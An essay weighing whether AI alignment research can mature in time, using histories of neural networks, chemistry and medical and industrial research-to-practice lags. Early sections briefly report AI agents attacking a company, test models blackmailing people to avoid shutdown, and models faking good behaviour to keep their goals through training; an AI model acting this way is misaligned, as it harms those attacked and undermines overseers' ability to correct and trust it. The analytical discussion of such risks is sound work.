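# How long new scientific and engineering fields took to mature, and what that suggests for AI alignment

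## The argument from past fields

AI alignment is the research problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than people. One way to judge its prospects is to look at how long after their founding earlier scientific and engineering fields took to produce results that people could rely on. If they usually took several decades, and very capable AI is only a few years away, then most current alignment research will come too late to help. The argument is intuitively appealing, but it combines several claims, and a person can accept some of them and reject others.

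### The problem and its deadline

In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, divides alignment into two parts. Goal alignment is whether a system tries to accomplish the goal it is given. Value alignment is whether it holds to broad principles, such as honesty, when its instructions conflict or its situation is unfamiliar. Pachocki thinks value alignment is the part that matters in the long run. Developers can train a system on many situations but not all of them, so they depend on its good behaviour carrying over to the rest, which researchers call generalization. Sometimes it carries over only in part. When OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Pachocki writes, they kept to a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that went against the spirit of their training.

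*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) gives two reasons why a remedy might need knowledge that nobody yet has. First, developers currently learn what to correct from people who read the record of what a model did and judge whether anything in it was wrong. If the model were much smarter than its overseers, they could read the record and miss the fault. Second, a model can behave well for bad reasons, for instance to get through training with its goals unchanged, and then behave differently where nobody can check. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at the AI company Anthropic, considers most current models "pretty well aligned", but he thinks researchers have so far met only the easy versions of both problems.

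To solve the hard versions of the alignment problem, researchers would have to predict how a system will act in situations where they cannot inspect it, and such predictions usually rest on theory. Pachocki writes that no satisfactory theory of generalization exists and that one is unlikely soon, "at least without the help of more powerful AI". In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Nate Soares says he thinks the prospects of aligning smarter-than-human AI are dim without some "science of artificial minds".

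This is urgent because AI is improving quickly, which leaves theory less time to catch up. Dario Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Pachocki expects jumps at least as large over the next few years. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes more capable models as also better aligned on several measures, but by too little to match the higher stakes. Pachocki thinks no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He and Amodei, who heads Anthropic, both work for firms that sell these systems, and a belief in fast progress suits their investors. The admission that safety lags behind deserves some weight because it serves those investors less well.

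### Base rates and reference classes

In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman illustrates forecasting from similar past cases with a story. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a school textbook on judgement and decision making. After about a year of weekly meetings, the team had an outline and a couple of chapters. He asked each member to write down how long the rest would take, and their estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox replied that about 40 percent had never finished and that, as far as he could recall, the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. The book took eight more years, and the schools never used it.

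The other curriculum teams were Kahneman's reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to learn from. The base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened in that set. Here, 40 percent of the teams failed, and those that succeeded took seven to ten years. Kahneman calls a forecast based on such figures the outside view, and a forecast based on the details of one's own plan the inside view. According to *The outside view*, a chapter on this method, Lovallo and Kahneman (2003) advise planners to identify a class of similar past projects, find the distribution of their outcomes, and place the new project at a suitable point along it.

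Fox had the relevant knowledge but still wrote down an estimate close to everybody else's, so alignment researchers, who know their own plans intimately, might also be too hopeful. The analogy is weaker in one respect, because Fox was comparing one textbook with other textbooks, while for alignment somebody has to decide which past fields count as similar, and there is no obvious list.

### The argument in premises

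Put carefully, the argument has five premises.

1. Aligning highly capable AI requires reliable output from a new foundational field.
2. Past fields of that kind took L years to get from founding to reliable output.
3. Alignment resembles those fields in whatever determined L.
4. The founding date of alignment is the year F.
5. Very capable AI will arrive before the year F + L.

Therefore most alignment agendas will not mature in time unless something changes.

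"Reliable output" means output that works under real conditions, including attack or rare failure, well enough that others build on it. An interesting paper or a good demonstration is not enough. An "agenda" is a line of alignment research with its own core question and methods. Two examples are interpretability, the attempt to read what a model is doing from its internal workings, and scalable oversight, the search for ways people can supervise systems that outperform them.

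Past fields took different lengths of time to mature, so L is a spread of values. The argument can therefore give only the fraction of comparable fields that had produced reliable output by the age alignment will have reached when very capable AI arrives. The argument also draws a conclusion about most of a field's agendas from premises about the field as a whole. An agenda that began ten years after the field has had ten years less to mature, so it is less likely to mature in time. On the other hand, one agenda that matured early might be enough, even if all the rest came too late.

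### What rejecting each premise involves

Rejecting premise 1 means holding that alignment can succeed without a new science. Jan Leike of Anthropic comes closest to this in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). He reports that simple interventions work very well on current models. Some early 2025 models would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's researchers added some training data and prompts, and this kind of misbehaviour fell to essentially zero on their tests in models from September 2025 onwards. Leike also argues that people only need to build a model that they can trust and that matches them at alignment research, and this model can then do the remaining work of aligning a superintelligence.

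This is the best argument against the premise, but even Leike does not reject the premise. He calls his main alignment measure very imperfect, and he says that aligning systems whose actions people can no longer understand is still an unsolved problem. Hubinger also favours automating the research, but he points out that aligning the automated researcher might already require some of the missing knowledge. If so, the new science is still necessary, though AI systems would do most of the work.

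Another objection to premise 1 is that safety may not come from grand discoveries. The early 2026 essay *how hard a problem is alignment* compares alignment with several past efforts and describes most safety work as adding layers of precautions and patching holes until the result is safe enough. It argues that alignment will probably resemble air or nuclear safety more than cryptography. But it grants that nobody could have made aircraft safe without first understanding how air flows, and that alignment may still lack an equivalent understanding.

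Premise 2 is a claim about history, and someone who rejects it holds that new fields often deliver quickly, or that their timing varies too much for any L to be useful. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks gives a rule of thumb that new research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach solid laboratory demonstrations, and some take much longer. This is one experienced person's impression, and a laboratory demonstration comes well before reliable output. Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment were more systematic. They recorded the histories of ten fields that set out to develop a technology, and judged when each became self-sustaining, meaning able to attract money and people without depending on a small group. Their work shows that researchers can collect such lags, but the results depend heavily on which fields they include. Snodin and Kinniment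 had trouble finding fields that made some progress and then faded, and Snodin is unsure how far the results generalize.

The opposing intuition, that fields look stuck until they suddenly move, is a fair reason to widen the spread of L but gives little reason to shorten L. Alexey Guzey, in *AI Alignment Is Turning from Alchemy Into Chemistry*, cites alchemy, flying machines and neural networks, all of which disappointed people for a very long time before they worked. Woods and Ace similarly argue that a new researcher might be a year away from the crucial insight. But in Guzey's cases the breakthrough came after decades or centuries of failure, and he picked them knowing that it came. He also admits that he does not know whether alignment has reached its own breakthrough.

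The argument depends mostly on premise 3. A field matures through the work people do, not the passage of time alone, and those people need adequate tools and some way of finding out when they are wrong. If the amount of work is what matters, calendar time is the wrong unit. *How hard a problem is alignment* instead uses researcher-years, the number of researchers multiplied by the years they worked. It estimates that making steam engines safe took 15,000 to 30,000 researcher-years, that all the rocketry leading up to and through the Apollo moon landings took about 3.5 million, and that alignment has received 3,600 to 27,000 so far. Language models produced most of these estimates, and different models gave widely different figures, so only the orders of magnitude mean much. The essay concludes that alignment is probably harder than steam safety and easier than Apollo, with a much shorter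 deadline than any of the comparison cases had.

On this accounting, money can shorten L by paying for more researchers, but not always. The same essay estimates that only 3,000 to 6,000 researcher-years have gone into the P versus NP problem, the open mathematical question of whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. The total is low largely because few people are able or willing to work on anything so abstract. If alignment needs a conceptual shift of that sort, hiring more researchers would do little to shorten L.

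Rejecting premise 3 isn't necessarily good news, either. In *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares observe that scientific communities usually reach the truth by first being wrong and then finding contrary evidence. They believe that with a superintelligence, the event that decisively proved researchers wrong would kill everyone. They argue that even after three hundred years of theoretical work, researchers would probably settle on a wrong answer if nobody could test it on much smarter systems. Much of the disagreement with them is about whether a first failure would be so final. But if they are right, past fields had a means of correction that alignment lacks, and the L estimated from those fields is too short.

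The start date in premise 4 has a large effect on the forecast. Suppose, for illustration, that L is 35 years. *How hard a problem is alignment* counts from 2001, when Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI*, so reliable output would come in 2036. Someone who thinks the early work hardly counts and starts from 2015 would get 2050. An earlier founding date therefore supports a more optimistic forecast, provided that the past fields used to estimate L are dated by the same rule.

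Rejecting premise 5 means believing that very capable AI will take longer than its developers expect, or that people will choose to delay it. Pachocki hopes for such a delay and expects voluntary slowdowns to become common. Premise 5 is also connected to premise 3. If very capable AI arrives early because AI has begun to speed up research, AI might speed up alignment research too, and an L estimated from fields that had no such help would then be too long.

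### A forecast or a check

People use the argument in two ways, which need different amounts of evidence. The strong use is to forecast that alignment will probably not be ready by a certain year. *how hard a problem is alignment* contains such a forecast. Its author guesses that the work is about 10 percent done, or perhaps 20 percent if routine labour is excluded. The number of researchers has been growing by roughly 20 percent a year, which would multiply the total work done by about two and a half in five years, bringing it to 25 or 50 percent. If growth rose to 50 percent a year, the total would quadruple, to 40 or 80 percent. The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that each researcher-year produces the same amount of progress, and the author calls the starting figure a gut feeling. A forecast from history would need a defensible list of past fields, including those that failed, and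 a reason to place alignment at a particular point in their range.

The weak use of past fields is to check optimism. When someone says that a research agenda will deliver in five years, we can ask which comparable field did so, or what is different this time. The past fields need only roughly resemble alignment for this purpose. Kahneman is similarly modest about his own method. He calls the accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke, and says only that a properly chosen reference class will show roughly where the answer lies. That estimate is a starting point, which should then be adjusted using specific knowledge about the case.

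Both uses depend on what happened in actual fields, and the histories of five fields bear on premises 2 and 3. Cryptography, the science of secret and tamper-proof communication, provides evidence on how long a field takes to produce methods that withstand deliberate attack. Computer security provides evidence on routine adoption, the point at which most practitioners who should use a known remedy do use it. Safety engineering, which has had to learn from accidents, provides evidence on reliability against rare failures. Molecular biology provides evidence on how a field gets from a basic discovery to a first useful product, and bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine and research, on how a field becomes self-sustaining and turns its conclusions into rules that outsiders follow.

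## When a field begins and when it is mature

A lag is the number of years between two events, so its length depends on which events we choose. For many fields the choice is far from obvious. Thomas Kuhn admits in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that labeling a long historical episode with one name, such as Newton or Franklin, is a simplification and that the choice of name is somewhat arbitrary. Dating such an episode to a single year is also a simplification, and the choice of year is also somewhat arbitrary.

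### Four beginnings and four ends

Four kinds of event have a reasonable claim to be the founding of a field:

- the first statement of the problem, when somebody writes down what the field is supposed to solve
- the first key result, on which later work builds
- the first organised community, such as a workshop or society whose members think they are working on the same thing
- the first dedicated funding, when somebody pays people to work on this problem in particular

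Four more can mark its maturity:

- first useful output, when outsiders put a product, method or rule from the field to practical use
- reliable output, which holds up even under attack or rare failure
- routine adoption, when most of the practitioners who should use the output do so
- a self-sustaining field, which is the end point that Snodin and Kinniment used for their ten technologies

These events can be decades apart, and they need not come in the order listed. Early AI had a community and money long before it had many useful results. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces its history through 45 interviews, archives and some 90,000 papers. The community dates from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. In 1963 the US defence research agency ARPA (later DARPA) gave MIT 2.2 million dollars, and for about three decades it sent similar sums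 every year to a few leading groups, with few conditions. The researchers mostly solved toy problems, such as small puzzles and artificial worlds of blocks, and their methods rarely worked on anything bigger. Thirty years after the workshop, the field still could not sustain itself, and its funding dried up when the best-known commercial products disappointed their buyers in the late 1980s.

The possible dates for a field's maturity can also be far apart. The free operating system Linux dates from 1991, and Brooks recalls that every computer science graduate student had heard of it within five years, but Microsoft adopted it only in 2012. In 1987 he attended a talk that showed a car driving itself on a freeway outside Munich. In August 2026 he wrote that Waymo, the clear leader in the American market, may operate about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny share of the city's cars.

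Brooks's estimate of ten to twenty years covers only the time to a solid laboratory demonstration, so people who quote it as the time a field needs to mature are using the shortest lag he gives. He estimates that software takes another twenty years or more to go from a well-engineered product to mass adoption, that hardware takes longer, and that a technology needs over fifty years of large-scale use to reshape the economy. In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, he describes one of his own contributions to robotics, which took thirty years to start becoming practical.

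### Neural networks

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, loosely modelled on brain cells, and training adjusts the strength of the connections. Three events could count as the start of the field. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published a mathematical model of the neuron in 1943. The Dartmouth workshop took place in 1956. David Rumelhart and colleagues published a paper in 1986 on backpropagation, a method for working out how much each connection contributed to an error, so that networks with several layers can learn.

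There are also two obvious end dates. In 2012 a network called AlexNet won the ImageNet competition, in which programs label the objects in photographs, with an error rate more than ten percentage points below that of any rival. In late 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, and neural networks that write text came into mass use.

| Starting event | Years to the ImageNet result (2012) | Years to mass use (2022) |
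|---|---|---|
| McCulloch–Pitts model (1943) | 69 | 79 |
| Dartmouth workshop (1956) | 56 | 66 |
| Backpropagation paper (1986) | 26 | 36 |

The longest lag in the table is three times the shortest, and every row is open to challenge. Brooks gives 1960 as the date of the type of artificial neuron that became standard, which would add another row. Dartmouth is a dubious start for neural networks because most of the leading people there wanted to build intelligence by manipulating symbols and regarded neural networks as a rival approach. One of them, Marvin Minsky, received much of the 1963 grant. In 1969 he and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, which proved that the simple networks of the day could not solve a class of easy problems, and interest in them collapsed for years. The founding of AI's community and the start of its funding are therefore poor evidence of when anybody began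 to support neural networks. Koch and Peterson call the 1986 backpropagation paper a rediscovery, so the key result also has an earlier date, though few people use it.

The end dates also have problems. The 2012 ImageNet result came from a contest, so it was a very convincing laboratory demonstration. Mass use in 2022 is closer to routine adoption, but the output was not yet reliable. Apollo Research's *We Need A 'Science of Evals'* (2024) cites a 2023 finding that subtle changes in prompt formatting could change the accuracy of widely used open-source models by up to 76 percentage points.

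Brooks says that neural networks were "sixty years in the research making", but doesn't say which two events he is counting between. The best fit is from his standard neuron of 1960 to the language models of the early 2020s. A reader could also get 17 years from the same account by counting from the first model to the standard neuron, which is within his range of ten to twenty years.

The lag also includes years when the central idea already existed. AlexNet had nearly the same design as LeNet, a network that Yann LeCun built in 1989. AlexNet was mostly larger, with eight hidden layers instead of three and 60 million adjustable parameters instead of 10,000. Training it required graphics chips, which Nvidia had made for video games and films, and 1.3 million labelled images. Much of the 23 years between LeNet and AlexNet was spent waiting for hardware and data, and more neural network researchers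 probably couldn't have shortened that wait much. A field that didn't need such chips might have progressed faster with the same number of people.

### Chemistry

Neural networks have too many plausible starting dates, while chemistry probably has no single correct one. The oldest surviving texts of Western alchemy come from Egypt in the first few centuries AD. Robert Boyle criticised the traditional view of what substances are made of in *The Sceptical Chymist* in 1661, and Antoine Lavoisier published his textbook in 1789. *AI Alignment Is Turning from Alchemy Into Chemistry* puts the change around 1700. Kuhn credits Boyle and the Dutch physician Herman Boerhaave with ending chemistry's early disorder, but he also counts Lavoisier's work among the great scientific revolutions. Either Boyle or Lavoisier could reasonably be called the founder of chemistry, and their books are 128 years apart.

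Choosing an earlier start date for chemistry doesn't help, because the alchemists and the chemists were working on different problems. The alchemists wanted to make gold, and their successors made progress after they gave up that aim and studied how materials behave. Measured from the first statement of the alchemists' problem, chemistry never reached the end point, since no chemist has turned lead into gold. Kuhn points out that new sciences took many of their first facts from established crafts such as metallurgy. Those crafts produced useful output before any of the founding dates, so the lag from Boyle to the first useful output would be negative.

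In the introduction to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn writes that historians struggle to date a new theory because their vocabulary makes a long process sound like a single event. Specialists have to rebuild older theory and reassess older facts to accommodate the new theory. This work takes time, and one person seldom finishes it.

### Whether a field needs a paradigm

Kuhn's marker of maturity is a field's first shared paradigm. A paradigm here means an achievement so impressive that most researchers in the field take it, along with the theories and methods it relies on, as the model for further work. In the stage before this, now called the pre-paradigm stage, several schools compete and each writer rebuilds the subject from its foundations. Without a theory for judging which facts matter, researchers collect them almost at random.

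His best example is electricity. In the early eighteenth century there were nearly as many theories of it as there were important experimenters. One group thought electricity was a fluid, and some of its members tried to bottle it, which led in the 1740s to the Leyden jar, a device that stores electric charge. Benjamin Franklin then explained how the jar worked. This success did the most to persuade other researchers to accept his theory, although it never explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. Research became more efficient once researchers stopped arguing about fundamentals.

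Useful work can come before a field's first paradigm, which makes the paradigm a less natural point from which to date the field's start. Kuhn writes that the pre-paradigm pattern is not "incompatible with significant discovery and invention", and the Leyden jar came before Franklin's theory of electricity. Some people read him more strongly. *mech interp lacks good paradigms*, an essay about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, takes him to mean that all research before a paradigm is mostly random fact-gathering. Kuhn also sets medicine, technology and law apart, because they exist mainly to meet a need outside the field. In the sciences, specialist journals and societies usually appeared when a field accepted its first paradigm, but in these practical fields they can appear without one. Alignment, if it belongs anywhere in this scheme, probably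 belongs with the practical fields.

Koch and Peterson write that after three decades of rival schools, AI became productive because of a new way of scoring programs. In 1985 a DARPA programme manager, Allen Sears, proposed a competition in speech recognition. Each team's program would transcribe previously unseen recordings, the team with the most accurate program would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. In the first contest, in 1987, a statistical model of a kind that linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering" narrowly beat a program built on hand-written rules. A year later, with five more teams invited, the statistical model won easily. Word accuracy was a crude measure that ignored grammar and meaning, but it settled a dispute that decades of argument had not. Other branches of AI copied the method, which became known as benchmarking.

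A defender of Kuhn could reply that the benchmark was itself a paradigm, which is partly right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* lists three functions of a paradigm in this sense: it suggests new puzzles, suggests ways to solve them, and sets the standard for judging solutions. A benchmark does the first and third but doesn't suggest how to solve anything, so supporters of quite different theories could all compete on it. AI researchers needed to agree only on what counted as success.

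The benchmarks led researchers to concentrate on accuracy and pay less attention to whether anybody could explain how a program reached its answers. After 2012 they converged on the approach that scored best, and in 2017 two prominent researchers used an award speech to compare the field with alchemy. This history is good evidence that a field can produce useful output without a shared theory, but a high average score on familiar kinds of data does not show that a system is reliable under attack. A benchmark also works only if somebody already knows the right answers. A person can check a transcript against a recording, but in the hard cases for alignment nobody can check whether a system is behaving well.

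Researchers do not always agree on whether their own field has a paradigm. Many call mechanistic interpretability pre-paradigmatic, but Lee Sharkey argues in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025) that the field has had a paradigm for some time, has been through two waves of work within it, and has recently entered a crisis. Because insiders may not be able to tell when a paradigm arrives, its arrival is a poor marker for measuring how long a field took to mature.

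### Maturity as trust in the tests

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, judges a field's maturity by whether outsiders can rely on its measurements. It describes three stages of development, using aviation as the example. In a nascent field, researchers are still defining basic terms and trying out procedures, as aviation pioneers did in the early 1900s when they were trying to make aircraft fly reliably. During maturation, companies, academics and officials come to agree informally on good practice. Apollo places this stage between about 1920 and 1950, with the US Air Commerce Act of 1926 and the 1944 international agreement to set up a civil aviation body as landmarks. A mature field has formal standards and statistical estimates of confidence, and lawmakers can build on its results. Apollo dates this stage in aviation from about 1960, nearly sixty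 years after the Wright brothers' flight of 1903.

AI testing would be in the last stage, a mature science, if researchers could say exactly what a test measures, how much of the range of possible inputs it covers, and whether the result would hold in other conditions. They could also support a claim that, for example, a bad outcome has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance under normal use. In January 2024 Apollo considered the testing of AI models nascent. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, later also worried that such tests were not mature enough for the decisions people expected to base on them.

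The scheme comes close to measuring reliable output, because it concerns when others can safely depend on the results. It is weak evidence about timing, because Apollo claims that most scientific and engineering fields go through a similar cycle but works through only one example, with rounded dates. A commenter on *we need a science of evals* also suggested that a "mature science" might still be missing something and need another breakthrough. Formal standards show that people agree on a test, but the test may measure the wrong thing.

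### Choosing dates after the fact

Someone who knows how a field turned out can get almost any lag by choosing the start and end dates. The history of neural networks gives two correct figures that support opposite conclusions about how fast science moves. It took 79 years to get from the McCulloch–Pitts model to ChatGPT, but only five to get from 2007, when Andrew Ng and his students showed how much graphics chips speed up the training of neural networks, to the ImageNet result.

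Honest people can make this mistake too. The 1943 model looks like a beginning because neural networks eventually worked. In the 1970s, when the approach was out of favor, a historian might have seen it as a curiosity. Researchers in a young field cannot tell which of their papers will later look like the founding one, or whether they have already written it. People therefore choose founding dates for past fields with hindsight, but can only guess at one for a current field such as alignment.

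A forecast can be wrong by decades if it uses one kind of start for past fields and another for alignment. Suppose someone measures how long past fields took to mature from their first key result, then adds that time to the year in which somebody first stated the alignment problem. For neural networks, the two kinds of start are as much as 43 years apart, so the forecast could be decades too early, and the opposite mismatch would make it decades too late.

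Any figure for how long a field took to mature should name the events that mark the start and the end. Readers can check "69 years from the McCulloch–Pitts model to the ImageNet result" and compare it with the time between the same kinds of events in other fields, but "neural networks took 69 years" is close to meaningless. Choosing the kinds of events before looking up the years is better still. The case histories below name both events for each lag and use reliable output as the main end point. Founding dates for the various alignment agendas also need to specify the event they refer to.

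## Measured lags between research and practical use

Economists and medical researchers have measured for decades how long research takes to become useful. Some of their samples are far larger than any collection of field histories. But almost all of their studies measure the lag for individual findings, drugs or inventions, whereas premise 2 of the argument is about whole fields. A field's lag contains many of these smaller lags, so the measurements help if we know which stretch of time each one covers.

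### The 17-year figure

The most quoted lag between research and practice in medicine is 17 years. Balas and Boren published that figure in 2000, Grant and colleagues in 2003, and Wratschko in 2009. Their agreement is less impressive than it looks because they did not all time the same interval.

| Estimate | Start | End | Where the 17 comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balas and Boren | Original research | Use in practice | The sum of average times from separate studies of separate stages |
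| Grant and colleagues | The oldest of four generations of papers behind an advance in newborn care | The most recent papers | The lag for three of five advances (the other two took 13 and 21 years) |
| Wratschko | Discovery of a drug | Sale of the drug | The top of a range that begins at 10 years |

Only Balas and Boren followed research all the way into practice, and their 17-year estimate is fragile. They added together stages that other people had measured on different topics. One source reported a range of 6 to 13 years, and using the full range changes the total from 17 years to between 17 and 23. Adding stages also assumes that each one starts when the last one ends, but doctors sometimes adopt a treatment before any guideline recommends it, and sometimes ignore the guideline for years.

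The agreement may be a coincidence, or it may arise because citation indexes and people's memories both cover only a limited period. If the longest lags are the hardest to document, different methods will all tend to miss them and arrive at similar averages.

Estimates of the return on research depend on the lag assumed. In 2008 a group of British health economists assumed a lag of 17 years and estimated that the health gains from the UK's cardiovascular research gave a return of 9 percent a year. With a lag of 10 years the return would have been 13 percent, and with 25 years it would have been 6 percent.

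Routine adoption, as defined here, is also a poor sign that research has produced reliable output. Doctors gave heart attack patients preventive lidocaine for 25 years with no evidence that it worked. Meanwhile, after researchers reviewed the evidence for clot-dissolving drugs, experts took six years to make them a standard recommendation for heart attacks.

Phipps, in *17 years from research to impact*, looked for similar figures outside medicine and found them in Hong Kong's 2020 assessment of its universities. Expert panels graded 264 case studies of research that had effects outside academia. The average lag ran from 7 years in planning and surveying to 19 in clinical dentistry, with clinical medicine at about 12 and philosophy at 16.5. These averages are rough because the 264 cases cover 41 subjects, or about six each. The assessors also accepted only impact within a fixed window, which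 excludes the longest lags.

### From first description to famous claim

In a 2008 paper in *Science*, Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues studied treatments that had become famous between 1990 and 2004, meaning that at least one study claiming a benefit had been cited at least 1,000 times. For each treatment, they measured the time from the first paper or patent that described how to prepare, isolate or synthesise the substance to the earliest of these highly cited studies. The cancer surgeon David Gorski discusses the paper at length on Science-Based Medicine.

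The median lag was 24 years. A quarter of the cases took less than 14 years, and a quarter took more than 44.

The famous claims that turned out to be wrong or exaggerated had a median lag of 44 years, compared with about 17 for the claims that held up. (This 17 measures a different span from the three earlier ones.) The difference is probably weak evidence about how fast good research moves. Vitamin E and estrogens had been available for decades before observational studies in the 1990s credited them with implausibly large effects on survival. For those substances, the lag measures how long the product had existed before someone overstated its benefits. The figure for claims that held up is therefore closer to the time research takes to produce reliable results, although a claim that nobody has yet refuted may still be wrong.

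The measured lag again depends on the start event. When the team counted from the first description of any drug in the same class, the overall median rose from 24 years to 27, and the figure for surviving claims rose from about 17 to 22. Even the first drug in a class can come long after the idea behind it. Gorski gives the example of Judah Folkman, who proposed in 1971 that doctors could treat cancer by stopping tumours from growing new blood vessels. A therapy for patients took about thirty years, and other researchers had suspected decades before Folkman that tumours depended on those vessels.

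### Histories of single treatments

Cockburn and Henderson (2000), in *Public-Private Interaction and the Productivity of Pharmaceutical Research*, used the histories of 21 significant drugs and interviews with company managers and scientists. In those histories, the time from the enabling science to the market ranged from 11 to 67 years and was typically 28. Because the lag varied sixfold even among successful products of one industry, any single number should be used with caution. They also found that public and company laboratories often influenced each other, so it is too simple to picture discoveries moving steadily from one to the other.

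Part of the lag came from companies not using what was already known. Cockburn and Henderson write that in the 1960s and 1970s, publicly funded results typically took many years to affect company research, and many firms made only limited use of them. The lag also varies by type of drug. Chandy and colleagues found in 2006 that drugs against infections took an average of 8.5 years from patent filing to product launch, compared with 15 years for drugs that act on the immune system.

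Adding up the lengths of research stages overstates the total lag when the stages overlap, as they did in screening for abdominal aortic aneurysm, a swelling in the body's main artery that can burst and kill. Researchers began a community study of screening in 1984 and reported the results in 1991, but the first randomised trial started in 1989. The community study therefore accounts for five years of the total lag, even though it took seven.

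Such histories also show that some of the delay is useful. Screening finds some aneurysms that would never have burst, and the surgery to repair them is risky, so researchers had to run a large trial to learn whether screening did more good than harm. Cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment, reached British patients late because the health service had too few trained therapists. The government could shorten that delay by paying for training, but skipping the screening trial would have risked harming patients.

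### Industrial products

The shortest well-known lag, about seven years, comes from industry. *Academic research and industrial innovation* (Mansfield, 1991) surveyed research executives at 76 major American firms in seven industries, including drugs, metals and information processing. Mansfield asked which of their new products and processes from 1975 to 1985 would have come at least a year later, if at all, without academic research from the preceding 15 years. The executives identified about 11 percent of the products and 9 percent of the processes. The seven years is the mean time for these from the academic finding to the first commercial introduction.

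Two of Mansfield's rules keep that number low. He left out academic research more than 15 years older than the product, and when a product needed several findings, he counted from the most recent. Suppose a firm launched a product in 1983 that relied on discoveries from 1950, 1968 and 1977. Mansfield would record a lag of six years. If all the discoveries dated from 1965 or earlier, the product would not be in his sample.

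He set the 15-year limit because he wanted to estimate the financial return on academic research, and distant benefits hardly affect that calculation. At an interest rate of 20 percent, a dollar that arrives in 20 years is worth about 3 cents today. He acknowledges that a great many new products rest on older science. Seven years was a sensible figure for his purpose, but people misuse it when they quote it as the time science needs to reach practical use.

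Mansfield's limit may not be the whole explanation. Gellman's earlier study of innovations from 1953 to 1973 had no such limit, and found an average lag of 7.2 years for those that came from universities. But Gellman studied inventions conceived at universities, and an invention usually comes later than the science it depends on.

The lag also varied with the size of the firm. Mansfield fitted the equation

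lag in years = 5.72 + 0.38 × (annual sales in billions of dollars) + 5.68 if the firm is in metals.

The equation predicts that a small firm outside metals would take about six years, and one with sales of 10 billion dollars about nine and a half. It accounts for only 30 percent of the variation between firms, so most of the differences had other causes.

Mansfield repeated the survey with 77 firms for 1986 to 1994 in *Academic research and industrial innovation* (1998). About the same overall share of products depended on recent academic research. AcaWiki's summary of the paper reports that the lag had become significantly shorter. Mansfield kept the 15-year limit, so the update doesn't show whether older science was also reaching the market faster.

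### Citation distance

Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones avoided relying on executives' memories by using citations instead. Ramberg (2017), in *The Surprisingly Short Journey from Ivory Tower to Patent Office*, describes how they joined nearly 5 million US patents from 1976 to 2015 and 32 million papers from 1945 to 2013 into one network. They then gave each paper a distance, D, from the nearest patent:

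1. If a patent cites the paper directly, D = 1.
2. If no patent cites it but a paper with D = 1 does, D = 2.
3. In general, D is one more than the smallest distance among the papers that cite it.
4. If no chain of citations leads from the paper to a patent, it has no distance.

For example, if a physicist cites a theorem, an engineer cites the physicist's paper, and a patent cites the engineer's paper, the theorem has D = 3 unless there is a shorter route. A patent's distance is likewise the number of citation links back to the nearest paper.

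Of the papers cited at least once, 80 percent connected through citations to a later patent, and 61 percent of patents connected back to a paper. When a patent cited a paper directly, the average gap was about six years. Indirect links typically took up to 20 years. Patents rarely cited mathematics papers directly, less often than papers in any other science, but many mathematics papers connected to patents through longer chains. Jones concluded that discoveries produce practical benefits in "a couple of decades, not 50 or 100 years in the future".

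That conclusion is too strong, because a patent application doesn't show that research has reached practical use. A drug company may need another decade or more to bring a patented drug to market, and many patents never lead to a product. The data also can't capture lags longer than about 70 years, since the network has no papers from before 1945 and no patents from after 2015.

Patent citations are an uncertain guide to which research an invention relied on. They mainly mark the legal boundary of what is new, so an inventor may cite a paper that contributed nothing and leave out one that was essential. Most papers cite many others, so after a few steps a chain of citations can reach a large part of the scientific literature. A connection at D = 5 is therefore even weaker evidence that the invention needed the paper.

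The method is still the best available for comparing the sciences, because it treats millions of papers the same way. Its results suggest that abstract work usually takes longer to reach an application than work that inventors can use directly. If progress in alignment depends on a theory of generalization, as Pachocki believes, the six-year figure for direct citations is probably the wrong estimate to use.

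### Lags that grow

In energy, the lag between research and practical use seems to have grown even as communication improved. *Tracing the Linkages Between Scientific Research and Energy Innovations* (Perrons, Jaffe and Le, 2020) measured the time from when a paper was published to when someone applied for an energy patent that cited it, using patents from 1970 to 2015. For clean energy, the average rose from about five years in the 1980s to about eight in the most recent decade studied. For fossil fuels and other "dirty" technologies, it was about 11 years in that decade.

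These figures cover only the middle of the process, leaving out the time researchers need to produce a publishable result and the time companies need to turn a patented device into something people buy. Perrons and his coauthors argue that a significant part of the delay in energy innovation comes before the high cost of equipment matters much. That cost is the conventional explanation for the delay.

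The rise may partly reflect how the lag was measured. Only about 2.8 percent of the patents cited any paper that Perrons and colleagues could trace, and those patents may not be typical. They also gave every citation equal weight, so a patent with fifty references counted fifty times as much as a patent with one. They point out that patent examiners can now find scientific papers more easily, which has probably increased the number of citations. Better searching might also turn up older papers, which would lengthen the measured lag even if inventors were working as fast as ever. Since Mansfield's lag fell and this one rose, the evidence does not support a general trend in either direction.

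### Research that never paid off

Most of these researchers started from a success and traced it back to its origins. Mansfield mentions two smaller studies from the 1960s that did the same. Project Hindsight covered about 20 weapons systems, and TRACES covered five major innovations. This method gives every case an end date, but it leaves out findings that never led to practical use.

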